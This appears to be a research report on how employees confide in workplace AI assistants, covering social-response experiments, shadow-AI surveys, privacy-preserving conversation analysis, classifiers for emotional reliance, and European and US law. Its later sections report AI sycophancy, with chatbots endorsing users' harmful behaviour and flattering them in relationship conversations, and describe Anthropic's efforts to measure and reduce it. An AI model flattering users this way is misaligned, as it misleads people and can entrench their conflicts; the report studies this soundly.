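### Do people treat computers as people?

In the 1990s Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford University ran a series of experiments on how people behave socially towards computers. They took a known finding about how people treat each other, replaced one of the people with a computer and repeated the experiment. They called this approach "Computers Are Social Actors" and argued that the rules of human interaction also apply between people and computers.

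People give kinder answers when an interviewer asks about his or her own performance than when somebody else asks. A 1994 experiment tested whether they are similarly polite to computers. Students learned facts from a computer and took a test, after which the computer praised its own teaching. Some students then rated the computer on the same machine, and others on an identical machine in another room. The average rating was 5.6 on the same machine and 4.5 on the other, as if the students were reluctant to criticise the computer directly. Only ten people took part in each condition.

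*The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) repeated the experiment with 132 people, following the original scripts. The average was 5.7 in both conditions. Heyselaar suggests that people respond socially only to technology that is still new to them, and that chatbots may lose this effect within a generation.

Heyselaar also raises another possible explanation, that people now assume computers share data and were therefore polite on both machines. The scores fit this fairly well, since both groups gave the computer about the same score as the students who were being polite in 1994. If politeness had disappeared, one might expect ratings nearer 4.5. Dutch participants in 2022 may also just have used the scale differently from Stanford students in the 1990s.

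*Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues that people should still respond socially to chatbots because the technology is new and gives richer social cues than a desktop computer did. This expectation does not come from a test of the politeness effect. *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026) also considers the basic theory valid, except possibly for desktop computers. Results for robots are less favourable. In *One size fits all?*, people treated robots less considerately than they treated other people.

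The evidence that people treat computers the *same* way they treat people is weaker than the evidence that they respond to computers socially. Shechtman and Horowitz, in *Media Inequality in Conversation*, had 130 students discuss by text which items would help them survive in a desert. All the replies came from a script, but the researchers told some students that their partner was a program and others that it was a student in the next room. Students who believed they had a human partner wrote longer comments, averaging 35 words instead of 28. They also made over four times as many statements that dealt with the relationship, such as compliments, remarks about themselves and hostile comments.

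*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) reviews 162 studies that compared human partners with artificial ones in the same role. People behaved less generously and less morally towards the artificial partners, for example by sharing less with them in economic games. But they disclosed about as much personal information to them as to human partners, and reported similar levels of rapport and empathy.

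This combination may matter for emotional use. An employee can tell an assistant about a divorce without believing that it cares and without feeling obliged to ask how it is doing. For some people, that may be an advantage over confiding in a colleague.

These experiments are a limited guide to current assistants. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) points out that the early studies typically used one session with a computer that followed fixed rules. They could not show what happens when an assistant remembers a quarrel the user mentioned last month and asks how it ended.

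### Predictions about everyday use

The cases and experiments suggest that emotional use of AI supplied by employers will usually start in tasks with personal content, such as appraisals, sick leave and conflicts with colleagues. To get a good draft of a difficult email, for example, an employee has to explain what makes it difficult. Some members of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI had begun with practical tasks, and an AOL user who typed "depression and medical leave" may have had both a practical question and a personal worry.

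*Intimate Exchanges* (Moon, 2000) identified two things that affect whether people reveal intimate information to a computer: reciprocity, where the computer offers information too, and the sequence of the exchange. An assistant that gives a sympathetic answer and then asks for more background may create similar conditions without anyone planning it.

Researchers could test the prediction by reading a sample of workplace conversations from the start of each one. The prediction would be wrong if most emotional conversations opened with feelings and no task, or if requests for help with a formula turned emotional as often as requests about an appraisal.

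Emotional use will probably also make up a small share of messages but involve many staff. Consumer chatbot figures support this, as does Microsoft's workplace data, though more weakly. Counts and colleagues estimate that about 10 percent of Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat use is personal. Just over 2 percent of messages are informal exchange or entertainment. Counselling others about personal matters, one of the work activities on their list, accounts for less than 0.5 percent of both what users wanted to do and what Copilot did, although their software might have classified a consoling reply as help with editing.

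Even a share that small could involve many people. If an employee has 200 conversations a year and each has a 0.5 percent chance of being emotional, the chance of at least one emotional conversation that year is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63 percent. If a few employees have most of the emotional conversations, the proportion of staff involved will be much lower.

Private talk made up far more of the traffic in some older cases. A telephone manager classed almost a third of calls as gossip, and most of the messages on Sergeant Quon's pager were private. This may be partly because a friend or lover writes back and starts new conversations, while an office assistant normally waits for the user. The prediction would be wrong if more than a tenth of AI conversations at an ordinary employer were emotional, or if fewer than one in twenty regular users had such a conversation in a year.

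Employees who can use the same assistant on a phone and an office computer will probably bring personal troubles to it more often on the phone. The history of the smartphone and Microsoft's consumer data both support this prediction. A phone is at hand straight after a bad meeting, and nobody at the next desk can read it. The prediction would be wrong if emotional conversations made up the same share of these employees' conversations on both devices.

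Finally, some staff will feel an update to the assistant as a personal loss. Replika's users had to adapt when its maker changed the chatbot, and some Bing users complained that Microsoft had removed its personality. A provider can change something close to an assistant's character, whereas a telephone company could raise the price of calling a sister but could not change who she was. This prediction would be wrong if a provider removed an assistant's memory or changed its tone and staff complained only about the effects on their work.

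### Would fear of the employer keep workplace AI impersonal?

Emotional use of workplace AI should fall when staff believe that someone at work can read their conversations. An employee who expects a manager to read about a panic attack has a reason not to mention it. The Minitel is the clearest precedent, since people returned terminals after engineers added a feature that saved the last page. Staff also had reason to be careful about intimate messages in work email.

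A stronger version of this argument is that fear will prevent any emotional use from developing at work. Research on other kinds of support gives this some backing. Employee assistance programmes offer staff confidential, employer-funded counselling. In *Comparing barriers to employee assistance program utilization*, many Canadian and American participants doubted that their sessions would stay confidential, and some did not want to go through human resources to get help. In *Promoting employee wellbeing and preventing non-clinical mental health problems in the workplace*, 69.2 percent of the people consulted thought confidentiality would concern employees "to a large extent". Participants in *Workplace Health and Wellbeing in Small and Medium Sized Enterprises (SMEs)* thought the fear of leaks might be worse in small organisations, and one employee suggested that people who turned down support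 might suspect a "hidden agenda" behind it.

Microsoft's low figures for personal matters fit this view at least as well as they fit the prediction of a small but widespread use. But someone who contacts a counsellor has already decided to seek help and has time to think about who might find out. An employee who drifts into confiding makes no such decision, and may have described a whole quarrel while trying to finish an email before thinking about who else could read it.

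Older research also suggests that people are less guarded with computers. Weisband and Kiesler (1996), in *Self Disclosure on Computer Forms*, combined 39 studies from 1969 to 1994 and found that people revealed more on a computer than on paper or in an interview. The average difference was 0.33 standard deviations, or 0.21 after they removed six unusual studies. The difference was larger when computers were compared with face-to-face interviews (0.62) than with paper forms (0.20), and it shrank over the years, perhaps because people learned more about computers.

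The effect was 0.26 when people were alone at the computer and 0.15 when they were not. This supports the idea that an audience inhibits disclosure, but the difference was only marginally significant. Someone in the room is also much harder to forget than a manager who might open a log next month. Weisband and Kiesler mention an unpublished experiment in which a small picture of the interviewer on the screen did not inhibit people as a real interviewer did. A notice on the screen that the employer may review conversations could be similarly easy to ignore.

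In more recent interviews for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), almost all participants said they shared more when a chatbot seemed empathic, and most did nothing to protect their privacy. One had talked to a chatbot at length about grieving for a father, and described how it recalled earlier conversations. A few used only text because they thought it was easier to get absorbed and reveal too much when speaking aloud. But another participant felt manipulated when a chatbot responded to their frustration and ignored the problem.

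None of these studies tested employees who knew that their employer might read what they typed to an AI assistant. Fear of being read will probably discourage people from opening a work assistant to confide in it, but do less to stop confidences that arise during a task. An employer could test this by clearly telling a random half of its offices that managers may read conversations. If emotional use was equally common in both halves, the prediction that observation reduces it would be wrong. The stronger view, that fear stops nearly all emotional use, would be right if staff at many employers almost never confided in work assistants, even in conversations about appraisals and conflicts, while the same staff confided in chatbots at home.

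### Where emotional use would go after a ban

If an employer bans emotional use of its assistant, some of that use will probably move to personal accounts. Bans on private email did not stop people from writing to their families, and smartphones later gave them another way to do it at work. An employee with a chatbot on their own phone can continue a conversation there in seconds.

Many employees already use personal or unapproved AI tools for work, a practice known as "shadow AI". The estimates vary widely:

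- The security company Netskope analysed cloud data from October 2024 to October 2025. It found that 47 percent of employees who used generative AI did so through personal accounts, according to TechCentral.ie's *Risky shadow AI use remains widespread* (2026).
- In Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026), 52 percent of employees admitted using AI tools without approval.
- A Lenovo survey of 6,000 staff at large organisations put use without oversight by the IT department at up to a third, according to HCAMag's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls*.
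- A survey of 1,020 employees for Resume Now, a careers website, found that 76 percent had used AI tools they had found themselves for work, as HCAMag's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* reports.

In the survey that produced the 76 percent figure, 41 percent had received no AI tools, training or guidance from their employer. Many therefore had no approved tool to use, so the figure does not mean that three-quarters of workers were breaking rules. Netskope's figure relies less on what people were willing to admit, but Netskope and Okta both sell security products and benefit when companies worry about unapproved software.

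An MIT study reported by Fortune (2025) found that 40 percent of companies had bought official subscriptions to AI language models, while employees at more than 90 percent regularly used personal AI tools. A company could count toward the second figure even if only some of its staff used them.

Employees may not see much difference between the accounts. The security firm Harmonic Security found that staff took the same tasks to whichever tool was most convenient, according to BriefGlance's *The Invisible AI Workforce* (2026). The article inconsistently describes its main figure, 64.5 percent, as both a share of employees and a share of the time. In a separate survey of 2,000 British and American employees, reported by TechIntelPro, 63 percent thought it acceptable to use AI without oversight if there was no approved option.

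All these figures concern work tasks. They show that staff have other AI tools they can use, but not that a ban moves emotional conversations to those tools. Some of these conversations might stop instead. A person who deliberately confides in the company's assistant has a good reason to open a personal account after a ban, while someone who started confiding during a task without planning to might never think of opening one. The prediction would be wrong if emotional use of the work assistant fell after a ban and the same employees, when asked in confidence, reported no increase in such use on their personal accounts.

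### The spreadsheet and the fax machine

These six tools are of limited use for prediction. They are interesting because people turned them to private use, so they can show how such a change happens but not how often. People never came to confide through many other office tools, and the features that seem to explain why they did so by telephone or email might be just as common among those tools.

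The spreadsheet is a useful comparison. It was on office screens all day, cost the employee nothing extra and could be as private as an unsent email. People did take it into private life, where it could hold a household budget or a wedding guest list. But a spreadsheet responds with calculations, so someone who typed a complaint about their manager into a cell would get no reply.

People have long confided in diaries, which do not reply, and they typed private worries into search boxes before those could hold a conversation. People therefore do not need a reply to write about private matters, but a reply probably makes them more likely to continue and to come back. The lack of one may explain why the search box generally did not become a confidant, even though people typed so many confessions into it.

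Two friends could have exchanged intimate letters by fax, but the machine was poorly suited to it because an office often had only one, in a shared space where an incoming page could lie in the tray until somebody picked it up. Each reply also meant preparing and sending another page. Email let people write and answer alone at their own desks, even though employers could read the messages later.

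The comparison suggests that two conditions matter most for a tool to become a confidant or companion: people can talk with it in ordinary language, and they believe nobody else is watching. An employer's AI assistant clearly meets the first condition. Whether it meets the second depends on what staff believe about their employer, so the other predictions depend heavily on the effect of monitoring.

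Two counterexamples, the spreadsheet and the fax machine, are a weak test, especially since everyone already knows how people used them. They also differ from the telephone in many other ways. A fairer test would list all the communication and office tools in use in a particular year, rate how well each one supports conversation and how private it seems, and only then look up how people used it.

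Employers could also run a new test of whether these two conditions matter. Many companies now supply both a conversational assistant and AI that only completes code or fills in spreadsheet cells. If the conditions matter, we would expect staff to make almost no emotional use of the completion tools, even if they spend more hours a day with them than with the assistant.

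## How an employer could monitor emotional use

An employer might monitor how staff confide in its AI assistant to measure how much emotional use there is, to notice when a conversation turns from work to something personal, or to find an employee who is at risk. These purposes need different data, and a method that suits one can be useless or harmful for another.

### Three aims and the data they need

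An employer can measure emotional use by sampling conversations and counting the emotional ones, without knowing who wrote them. To also count the people involved, the employer must link each person's conversations, for example with a random code.

Software has to follow the messages in sequence to detect when a conversation becomes emotional. In the earlier example of the angry email, this happened when the worker described the quarrel, and a single label for the whole conversation would not show when the change occurred. Software could detect the change as it happened, without storing the messages or identifying the worker.

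To identify an employee at risk, an employer would need to know who wrote the messages and would often need weeks of them. OpenAI notes that signs of risk can be subtle, spread across messages or buried in ordinary conversation. Even a complete transcript may not show whether the employee still sees friends. The employer would also need someone qualified to respond.

Named transcripts also invite function creep. A company that keeps them to protect vulnerable staff could later search them for complaints about managers.

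### How Clio analyses conversations in bulk

Anthropic has published the most detailed account of how to measure chatbot use without having people read the conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the system it built for this. Anthropic has since renamed it Anthropic Insights, and in 2026 it ran studies designed by three outside research groups. The analysis has five main steps:

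1. Anthropic draws a random sample. Each outside group's study used about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026.
2. A model reads each conversation and answers fixed questions about it, such as what the user wants. Its instructions tell it to leave out private information.
3. Software tallies the answers to multiple-choice questions. It converts open-ended answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then groups similar ones into clusters.
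4. The system drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts.
5. A model writes a title and summary for each remaining cluster, and another check removes clusters that still contain private information.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew. Clio assigned 94 percent to the right category, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. They estimated that analysing 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81, so most employers could afford to do something similar.

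The 94 percent figure applies only to topics. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that the original research did not validate questions about users' emotional states. One of the three outside groups, based at the University of Oxford, was studying how people feel while using Claude. Anthropic withheld the results of one of that group's questions because it strongly suspected that poor wording had produced misleading descriptions.

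A model also tends to find whatever a question presupposes. If it is asked what is troubling the user, it will name a problem in every conversation, including those about spreadsheets. Anthropic therefore advises researchers to give the model an option such as "nothing notable". It also recommends using fixed categories rather than clusters to measure how common something is, because clusters change from one run to the next and their titles tend to describe their most worrying conversations.

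Clusters are also a poor way to detect drift, because each conversation is assigned to only one. Anthropic estimates that roughly 10 percent of conversations on its Claude website and app span several topics. A conversation that started with editing an email and moved on to a divorce might appear only under "editing emails".

### What an employer could copy

An employer could copy the sampling and the multiple-choice tally fairly easily. It might ask a model whether the user brought up feelings or personal troubles in the first message, later, or not at all. The answers would show what share of conversations were emotional and what share of those started with something else.

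An employer would need to check those answers against human judgement. Anthropic had the outside groups test their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude conversations. An employer would do better to ask volunteers for real workplace conversations and have two people label them independently.

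The separation between researchers and transcripts is harder to copy. Anthropic's outside researchers never saw a conversation, and Anthropic's staff reviewed every cluster before sharing it. An employer may already hold the transcripts and know the people who wrote them. It could ask an outside body to run the analysis and return only totals, but staff would have to trust that nobody at the company would look at the originals. Anthropic left business accounts out of the pilot, so the pilot provides no precedent for analysing an employer's conversations this way.

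### Why small workforces weaken anonymity

Anthropic counts it as a privacy breach if somebody can attribute a sensitive fact to a small, recognisable group, for example by narrowing a cluster down to twenty real people. Such narrowing matters much less if the cluster is about liking to swim than if it is about ending a romantic relationship. Many teams have fewer than twenty members, so even a cluster with no names could expose them.

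Anthropic tests its data against an outsider who can use the web, public records and AI models, but a manager knows things an outsider doesn't, such as who has been off sick, who has stopped wearing a wedding ring and who was in the office on the day in question.

Hiding small numbers does not always help, because people can sometimes recover them by subtraction. In another of Anthropic's examples, a report on 100 conversations lists 70 percent as low frustration and 29 percent as medium, which reveals that the one remaining conversation showed high frustration. Similarly, if an employer published a company total and the figures for every department except one, anyone could work out the missing figure.

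Minimum group sizes can also leave a small employer with nothing to report. Suppose 200 employees each have 200 conversations a year, and 0.5 percent are emotional. That makes 200 emotional conversations a year, or about 17 a month. With a minimum of 50 conversations, a monthly report would show none of them. A yearly total would meet the minimum, but the employer could not divide it by department without exposing small groups.

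Researchers disagree about how strong these protections are, even for large datasets. Specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users in the data from Anthropic's pilot and failed. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) found in *CLIOPATRA* that layered protections of this kind can leak private details, and they do not accept that the Imperial audit settles the question.

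A mathematical guarantee is possible. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, designed a system at Google that uses differential privacy, which limits how much any one conversation can affect the published result. If M is the analysis, and x and x′ are two datasets that differ by one conversation, then for every possible set of results E:

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ protect people better. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, adding or removing a conversation can raise the probability of any result by at most about 11 percent. Someone reading the report would therefore learn very little about whether a particular conversation was in the data.

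The system does this partly by adding random errors to its counts. With ε at 0.1, a standard method would change a single count by about 10 on average. An error of that size hardly matters when the true count is 2,000, but it makes a monthly count of 17 nearly useless. The guarantee applies to each conversation separately, so an employee who confided in the assistant thirty times would have weaker protection unless the employer treated all thirty conversations as a single record.

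### Classifiers for emotional use

A classifier is software that decides whether a message or conversation belongs to a category. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) built 25 classifiers at OpenAI, used them with researchers at the MIT Media Lab, and published them in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*. Each one prompts a language model with a question, such as whether the chatbot called the user by a pet name, and the model answers yes, no or unsure.

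Five broad classifiers first look for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem and possible dependence. If any of them gives a positive result, the system applies the related ones from a set of 20 more specific classifiers. This saves computing, because most conversations contain little emotion and need only the first stage. Of the 20 specific classifiers, twelve examine what the user writes, six examine what the chatbot writes, and two examine an exchange between them.

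Phang and colleagues ran the classifiers on more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations without having people read them. They then calculated what share of each user's conversations each classifier had flagged. These per-user figures distinguish someone who mentions loneliness once from someone who mentions it every day, which Clio's totals cannot do. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional signs.

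OpenAI had to link conversations to accounts to produce such figures, although it stored only the classifiers' answers for the study. An employer would likewise have to link conversations to staff accounts. A table showing that employee 4417 had signs of loneliness in 60 percent of conversations would be sensitive even without the transcripts.

Phang and colleagues checked each classifier against only a small set of examples, and they present the results as descriptive statistics, not precise accounts of individual conversations. The main analysis covered only spoken conversations in English. In a preliminary comparison, most classifiers flagged spoken conversations three to ten times as often as typed ones, so the results may not apply to an office assistant that people mostly type to.

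Long conversations are also more likely to be mislabeled if one flagged message is enough to label the whole conversation emotional. If a classifier wrongly flags 1 percent of unemotional messages and its errors are independent, a conversation with 50 such messages has about a 40 percent chance of receiving the wrong label. For the main analysis, the researchers had the model judge each conversation as a whole instead.

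In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI later estimated that about 0.15 percent of users active in a given week, and 0.03 percent of messages, showed signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI warned that such cases are so rare that small changes in method can greatly change the figures. Experts also disagree about which replies are desirable in sensitive conversations. Clinicians who judged ChatGPT's replies on this agreed with each other 71 to 77 percent of the time.

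### Detecting relational risk

Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, tested whether language models can recognise unhealthy reliance in conversations. They define emotional overreliance as reliance that becomes increasingly intense, compulsive or exclusive, or that reduces a person's autonomy. They used earlier research to list 14 behaviours that may indicate it, including treating the chatbot as a genuine companion, letting it judge emotional matters and claiming that only the chatbot can meet one's needs.

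One study analysed 114 conversation histories donated by 110 adult users of the companion products Replika and Character.AI. At least one of the behaviours studied appeared in 63.2 percent of the histories, but only 9.8 percent of users' messages contained one. Signs that the relationship had harmed the user appeared in 10.5 percent of the histories. Most people who showed the behaviours therefore showed no sign of harm, and an employer that treated every such behaviour as a danger would usually be wrong.

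The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision, the share of flags that are right, with recall, the share of real cases that the detector catches. A perfect detector scores 1. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, at least one combination of model and instructions met the researchers' standard, which included an F1 of at least 0.70. The best scores ranged from 0.70 for treating the chatbot as a genuine companion to 1.00 for feeling less alone, though feeling less alone appeared only seven times. The best score for claims of exclusivity was 0.96.

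No model detected the other two behaviours: returning compulsively to the chatbot and no longer needing to talk to other people. These were also the rarest, with six examples between them. This is a serious gap for an employer, because withdrawal from other people is much closer to emotional reliance than a warm remark to a chatbot is.

The scores would also be worse in ordinary use. The researchers tested with four negative examples for every positive one, and they caution that precision would differ at natural rates. A detector with 90 percent precision and 90 percent recall in such a test would have wrongly flagged 2.5 percent of the negative examples. At the same error rates, among 10,000 messages of which 70 showed the behaviour, it would catch 63 and wrongly flag about 248, so only about a fifth of its flags would be right. The real result might be somewhat better, since half of the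 negative examples in the test were deliberately difficult.

Detecting a change during a conversation would be even harder. The models in the test could use up to five messages before the one they were judging and five after it. Software monitoring a live conversation does not have the later messages, so it would have to act on less evidence or wait. Nguyen and colleagues recommend responding to recurring patterns instead of single signs, which would reduce false alarms but delay any response.

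### Fourteen right, two hundred wrong

The same arithmetic applies to people. If 0.15 percent of an employer's 10,000 staff rely heavily on the assistant, that is 15 people. A detector with 95 percent sensitivity and 98 percent specificity would flag 95 percent of those heavy users and correctly leave alone 98 percent of everyone else. These accuracy figures are illustrative and do not describe any real product.

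| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relies heavily | 14 | 1 | 15 |
| Does not rely heavily | 200 | 9,785 | 9,985 |
| Total | 214 | 9,786 | 10,000 |

The detector finds 14 of the 15 people who rely heavily on the assistant, but it also flags about 200 who do not, so only about 7 percent of its flags are right. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

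Repeating the test makes this worse. If the employer ran it every week and each week's errors were independent, an employee with no problem would have a 65 percent chance of being wrongly flagged at least once in a year. In practice, the test would probably wrongly flag the same people repeatedly, such as a counsellor who drafts notes about clients or a manager who often writes about staff illness.

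Raising the detector's specificity to 99.9 percent would reduce the number of people wrongly flagged to about 10, and 59 percent of its flags would be right. OpenAI's own system may perform this well, since a detector that wrongly flagged 2 percent of users could not produce an estimate of 0.15 percent unless somebody corrected for its errors. But OpenAI's announcement does not include the system's sensitivity or specificity, and an employer could not assume that a detector would work equally well on office conversations.

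The imperfect detector would still be useful for counting something common. If 20 percent of staff made some emotional use of the assistant, a detector with the same accuracy would flag 20.6 percent, which is close enough for most purposes. An employer can therefore estimate how widespread emotional use is, even with a tool unfit for picking out individuals.

The harm a false flag does depends on the response to it. An assistant that shows a helpline number to someone who doesn't need it does little harm. But if human resources calls 200 people to ask about their attachment to a chatbot, most of them will learn, for no good reason, that the company has been analysing their private remarks.

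### The law in Europe

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, meaning data about a person's body or behaviour, such as their face or voice. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, the European Commission's guidelines confirm that the ban doesn't cover inferring emotions from written text.

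An employer could therefore analyse what staff type to an assistant without breaching this article, but not their tone of voice when they speak to it. The law firm Freshfields notes that typing style also counts as biometric data, so software that judged someone's mood from how they type would fall under the ban. The medical exception does not cover general monitoring for stress or burnout.

The exclusion of text from the ban is less certain than it sounds. Another law firm, Lewis Silkin (2025), reports that the draft guidelines gave the example of analysing the tone of an article, which is very different from searching an employee's messages for distress. The guidelines are also non-binding, as Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices*. The ban exists mainly because employees are in a weak position to object, and this is equally true when the employer analyses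 text.

The EU amended the Act in 2026 without closing this gap. Two new bans apply from 2 December 2026 to AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, according to *Digital Omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The National Law Review reports that the amendment also postponed the duties for many "high-risk" systems, including those used in employment, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Software that flagged staff for emotional reliance would probably count as high-risk, because that category includes AI that monitors and evaluates workers' behaviour.

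The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to text. An employer needs a lawful basis and a specific purpose for analysing conversations, must collect no more than that purpose requires, and must tell staff about the analysis. Employees' consent is rarely a safe basis, because they may not feel free to refuse. Information about health, including mental health, has extra protection. The employer would normally have to assess the risks in writing before monitoring began. Courts would also apply the principles from *Bărbulescu*, considering whether the employer gave notice and whether a less intrusive method was available.

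Regulators have enforced these duties in similar cases. In 2022 the Hungarian authority ordered Budapest Bank to stop using AI to analyse emotions in voice recordings. It treated the recordings as ordinary personal data, so the ruling did not depend on calling them biometric. It also held that the bank had to weigh its employees' interests separately because of their subordinate position. *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management* (2026) cites a record fine against the clothing company H&M in 2020. Managers at a German service centre had kept notes on employees' illnesses and family problems, some of which they had learned about in friendly conversations.

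Employees may also have a say through a works council, a body they elect to represent them. In Germany, an employer needs the works council's agreement before it introduces technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. In 2024 a labour court in Hamburg held that this requirement did not apply where staff used ChatGPT through personal accounts, because the employer could not see what they typed. That reasoning would not cover an assistant that gives the employer access to transcripts. Works councils' powers vary between countries, and many small firms have no council.

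### The law in the United States

American employers have much more freedom. The main federal law, the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, generally forbids intercepting electronic messages, but makes an exception if one party consents. It also lets the provider of a communications service look at messages stored on it. A private employer will usually be within the law if it runs the assistant and has told staff in a written policy that it may read their conversations. Public employers must also respect the constitutional limits that the Supreme Court applied in *Quon*.

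Some states, such as New York, Connecticut and Delaware, also require employers to give notice of electronic monitoring. None of the three forbids the monitoring.

Disability law may be a stronger limit on searching for individuals at risk. The Americans with Disabilities Act allows employers to make medical inquiries about employees only if the inquiries are job-related and necessary for the business. Using a tool that tries to detect depression from conversations might count as a medical inquiry, but tallying emotional conversations across the whole company probably would not.

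### Would monitoring stop people from seeking help?

An employee who has nobody else to talk to may stop confiding in the assistant after learning that the employer analyses conversations. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that some users may find Clio invasive despite its privacy protections. Employees have more reason to worry, because the organisation analysing their words can also dismiss them. They also cannot easily check a promise that nobody will read the transcripts. Pillsbury fired Michael Smyth after making a similar promise about email.

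Monitoring may also distort its own results. If emotional use fell after the employer announced the monitoring, the employer would not know whether staff felt better, had moved to their own phones or had stopped talking about their troubles altogether. Secret monitoring would avoid this problem, but it would normally be unlawful in Europe and would do great damage anywhere if staff found out.

An employer might want to monitor emotional use because the assistant could be giving bad advice to people in distress without anyone at the company knowing. But the employer can check for this without reading what staff write, by testing the assistant on invented conversations, as OpenAI does before it releases a model. On more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about emotional reliance, an updated version of GPT-5 behaved as intended 97 percent of the time, according to OpenAI's automatic scoring,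 compared with 50 percent for the previous version.

An anonymous survey is the main alternative to analyzing transcripts for measuring emotional use. It can cover personal accounts as well as the company's assistant. Unlike transcripts, it can also show whether talking to AI helped and whether it replaced a conversation with a colleague. A survey deters people less from confiding in AI, since they choose what to reveal.

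People answering an anonymous survey may misjudge or misreport their own behaviour. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, participants on average disagreed with statements from existing questionnaires on AI dependence, such as "I rely too much on AI chatbots". They may not have been dependent, or the statements may not have matched how they experienced dependence. People who answer voluntary surveys can also differ from those who ignore them. Phang and colleagues therefore combined a survey with conversation data, but this required linking the answers to user accounts, which is impossible with an anonymous survey.

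Small teams also make surveys difficult, but a technique called randomised response can help. Each employee privately tosses a coin before answering whether they have confided in the assistant. Those who get heads answer "yes" regardless, and those who get tails answer honestly. A "yes" then reveals little about any one person. If 60 percent of all answers are "yes", about 50 percentage points come from employees who got heads. The other 10 come from the half who answered honestly, so about 10 in 50, or 20 percent, of staff have confided in the assistant.

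The protection makes the estimate less accurate. With 400 answers, the margin of error on that 20 percent would be about 10 percentage points either way, compared with 4 for a direct question. An employer could still learn whether emotional use is rare or common, without opening any conversations.

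## How emotional use could be limited or redirected

An employer that finds its staff often confide in the AI assistant has to decide whether to do anything about it. Some measures are up to the provider, which trains the model and decides what it can remember. The employer can give the assistant instructions, switch off some features and set rules for staff. There is little direct evidence on how these measures affect employees, so most of the evidence below comes from consumer products.

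### Training a model to disagree

A worker who describes a quarrel with a colleague gives only one side of it. A sycophantic assistant may agree that the colleague is impossible, which is comforting but could make the quarrel harder to settle. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis of a bill on chatbots and children, cites a 2026 study in *Science* which found that AI endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49 percent more often than people did. After a single conversation with a sycophantic AI, the study's participants were less willing to repair a conflict and more convinced that they were right. Users also came to trust such AI more.

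Providers can train a model to be less sycophantic. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes one attempt. The company used software to grade about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what to do in their personal lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9 percent of them, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality. Anthropic chose to work on relationships because that topic had the largest number of sycophantic conversations.

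Claude's tendency to give way under pressure seemed to be a small part of the problem. It was sycophantic in 18 percent of conversations where the user disputed its answer and 9 percent where the user did not. People disputed its answers in 21 percent of conversations about relationships, compared with an average of 15 percent for other subjects. At those rates, the six extra disputed conversations in every hundred would add only about half of one sycophantic conversation, which explains little of the gap between relationships and other subjects. It may matter more that Claude heard only one side of the story.

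Anthropic wrote artificial conversations about relationships that imitated the ways people push back, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or giving a lot of one-sided detail. Claude produced two replies to each, and a second copy of Claude graded how well they followed Anthropic's written principles for Claude's behaviour. Anthropic used this material in training its next models.

It then ran what it calls a stress test, using real conversations that users had shared through a feedback button and in which earlier Claude models had been sycophantic. It gave a new model part of each conversation, presented the earlier replies as the model's own, and graded what the model wrote next. Sycophancy is harder to avoid in this test than in a new conversation because Claude tends to stay consistent within a conversation. In conversations about relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic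 about half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6.

The 25 percent sycophancy rate in relationship conversations came from a random sample, but the halving was measured in conversations that Anthropic had chosen because they had gone badly. The rate in ordinary relationship conversations therefore may not have fallen to about 12 percent.

The test also cannot show that the new training material caused the improvement, because Opus 4.7 differed from Opus 4.6 in many other ways and Anthropic had no version trained without the material to compare it with. Sycophancy fell on other subjects too, which could be an effect of the material or of some other change. The test may also have favoured Opus 4.7 if it used conversations in which Opus 4.6 had already failed. To isolate the cause, Anthropic would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the relationship material and one without,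 and test both on conversations chosen independently of either model.

Reducing sycophancy may not reduce emotional reliance. OpenAI has tested for reliance separately, and an updated GPT-5 did much better than the previous version, but the test used invented conversations. Neither company's test measured whether people came to depend on the chatbot less. People might even trust a frank assistant more than a flattering one, and so confide in it more. An assistant that treats every complaint as one-sided could also discourage a worker who is really being bullied.

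### A less personal tone

A provider can make a model less warm for everyone, and a deployer can instruct its own assistant to be brief and businesslike. The best-known sudden change in tone came in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model that many users were attached to, with GPT-5. OpenAI had described GPT-4o's behaviour as "overly flattering or agreeable". After protests, the company brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers within days, then removed it from ChatGPT again in February 2026.

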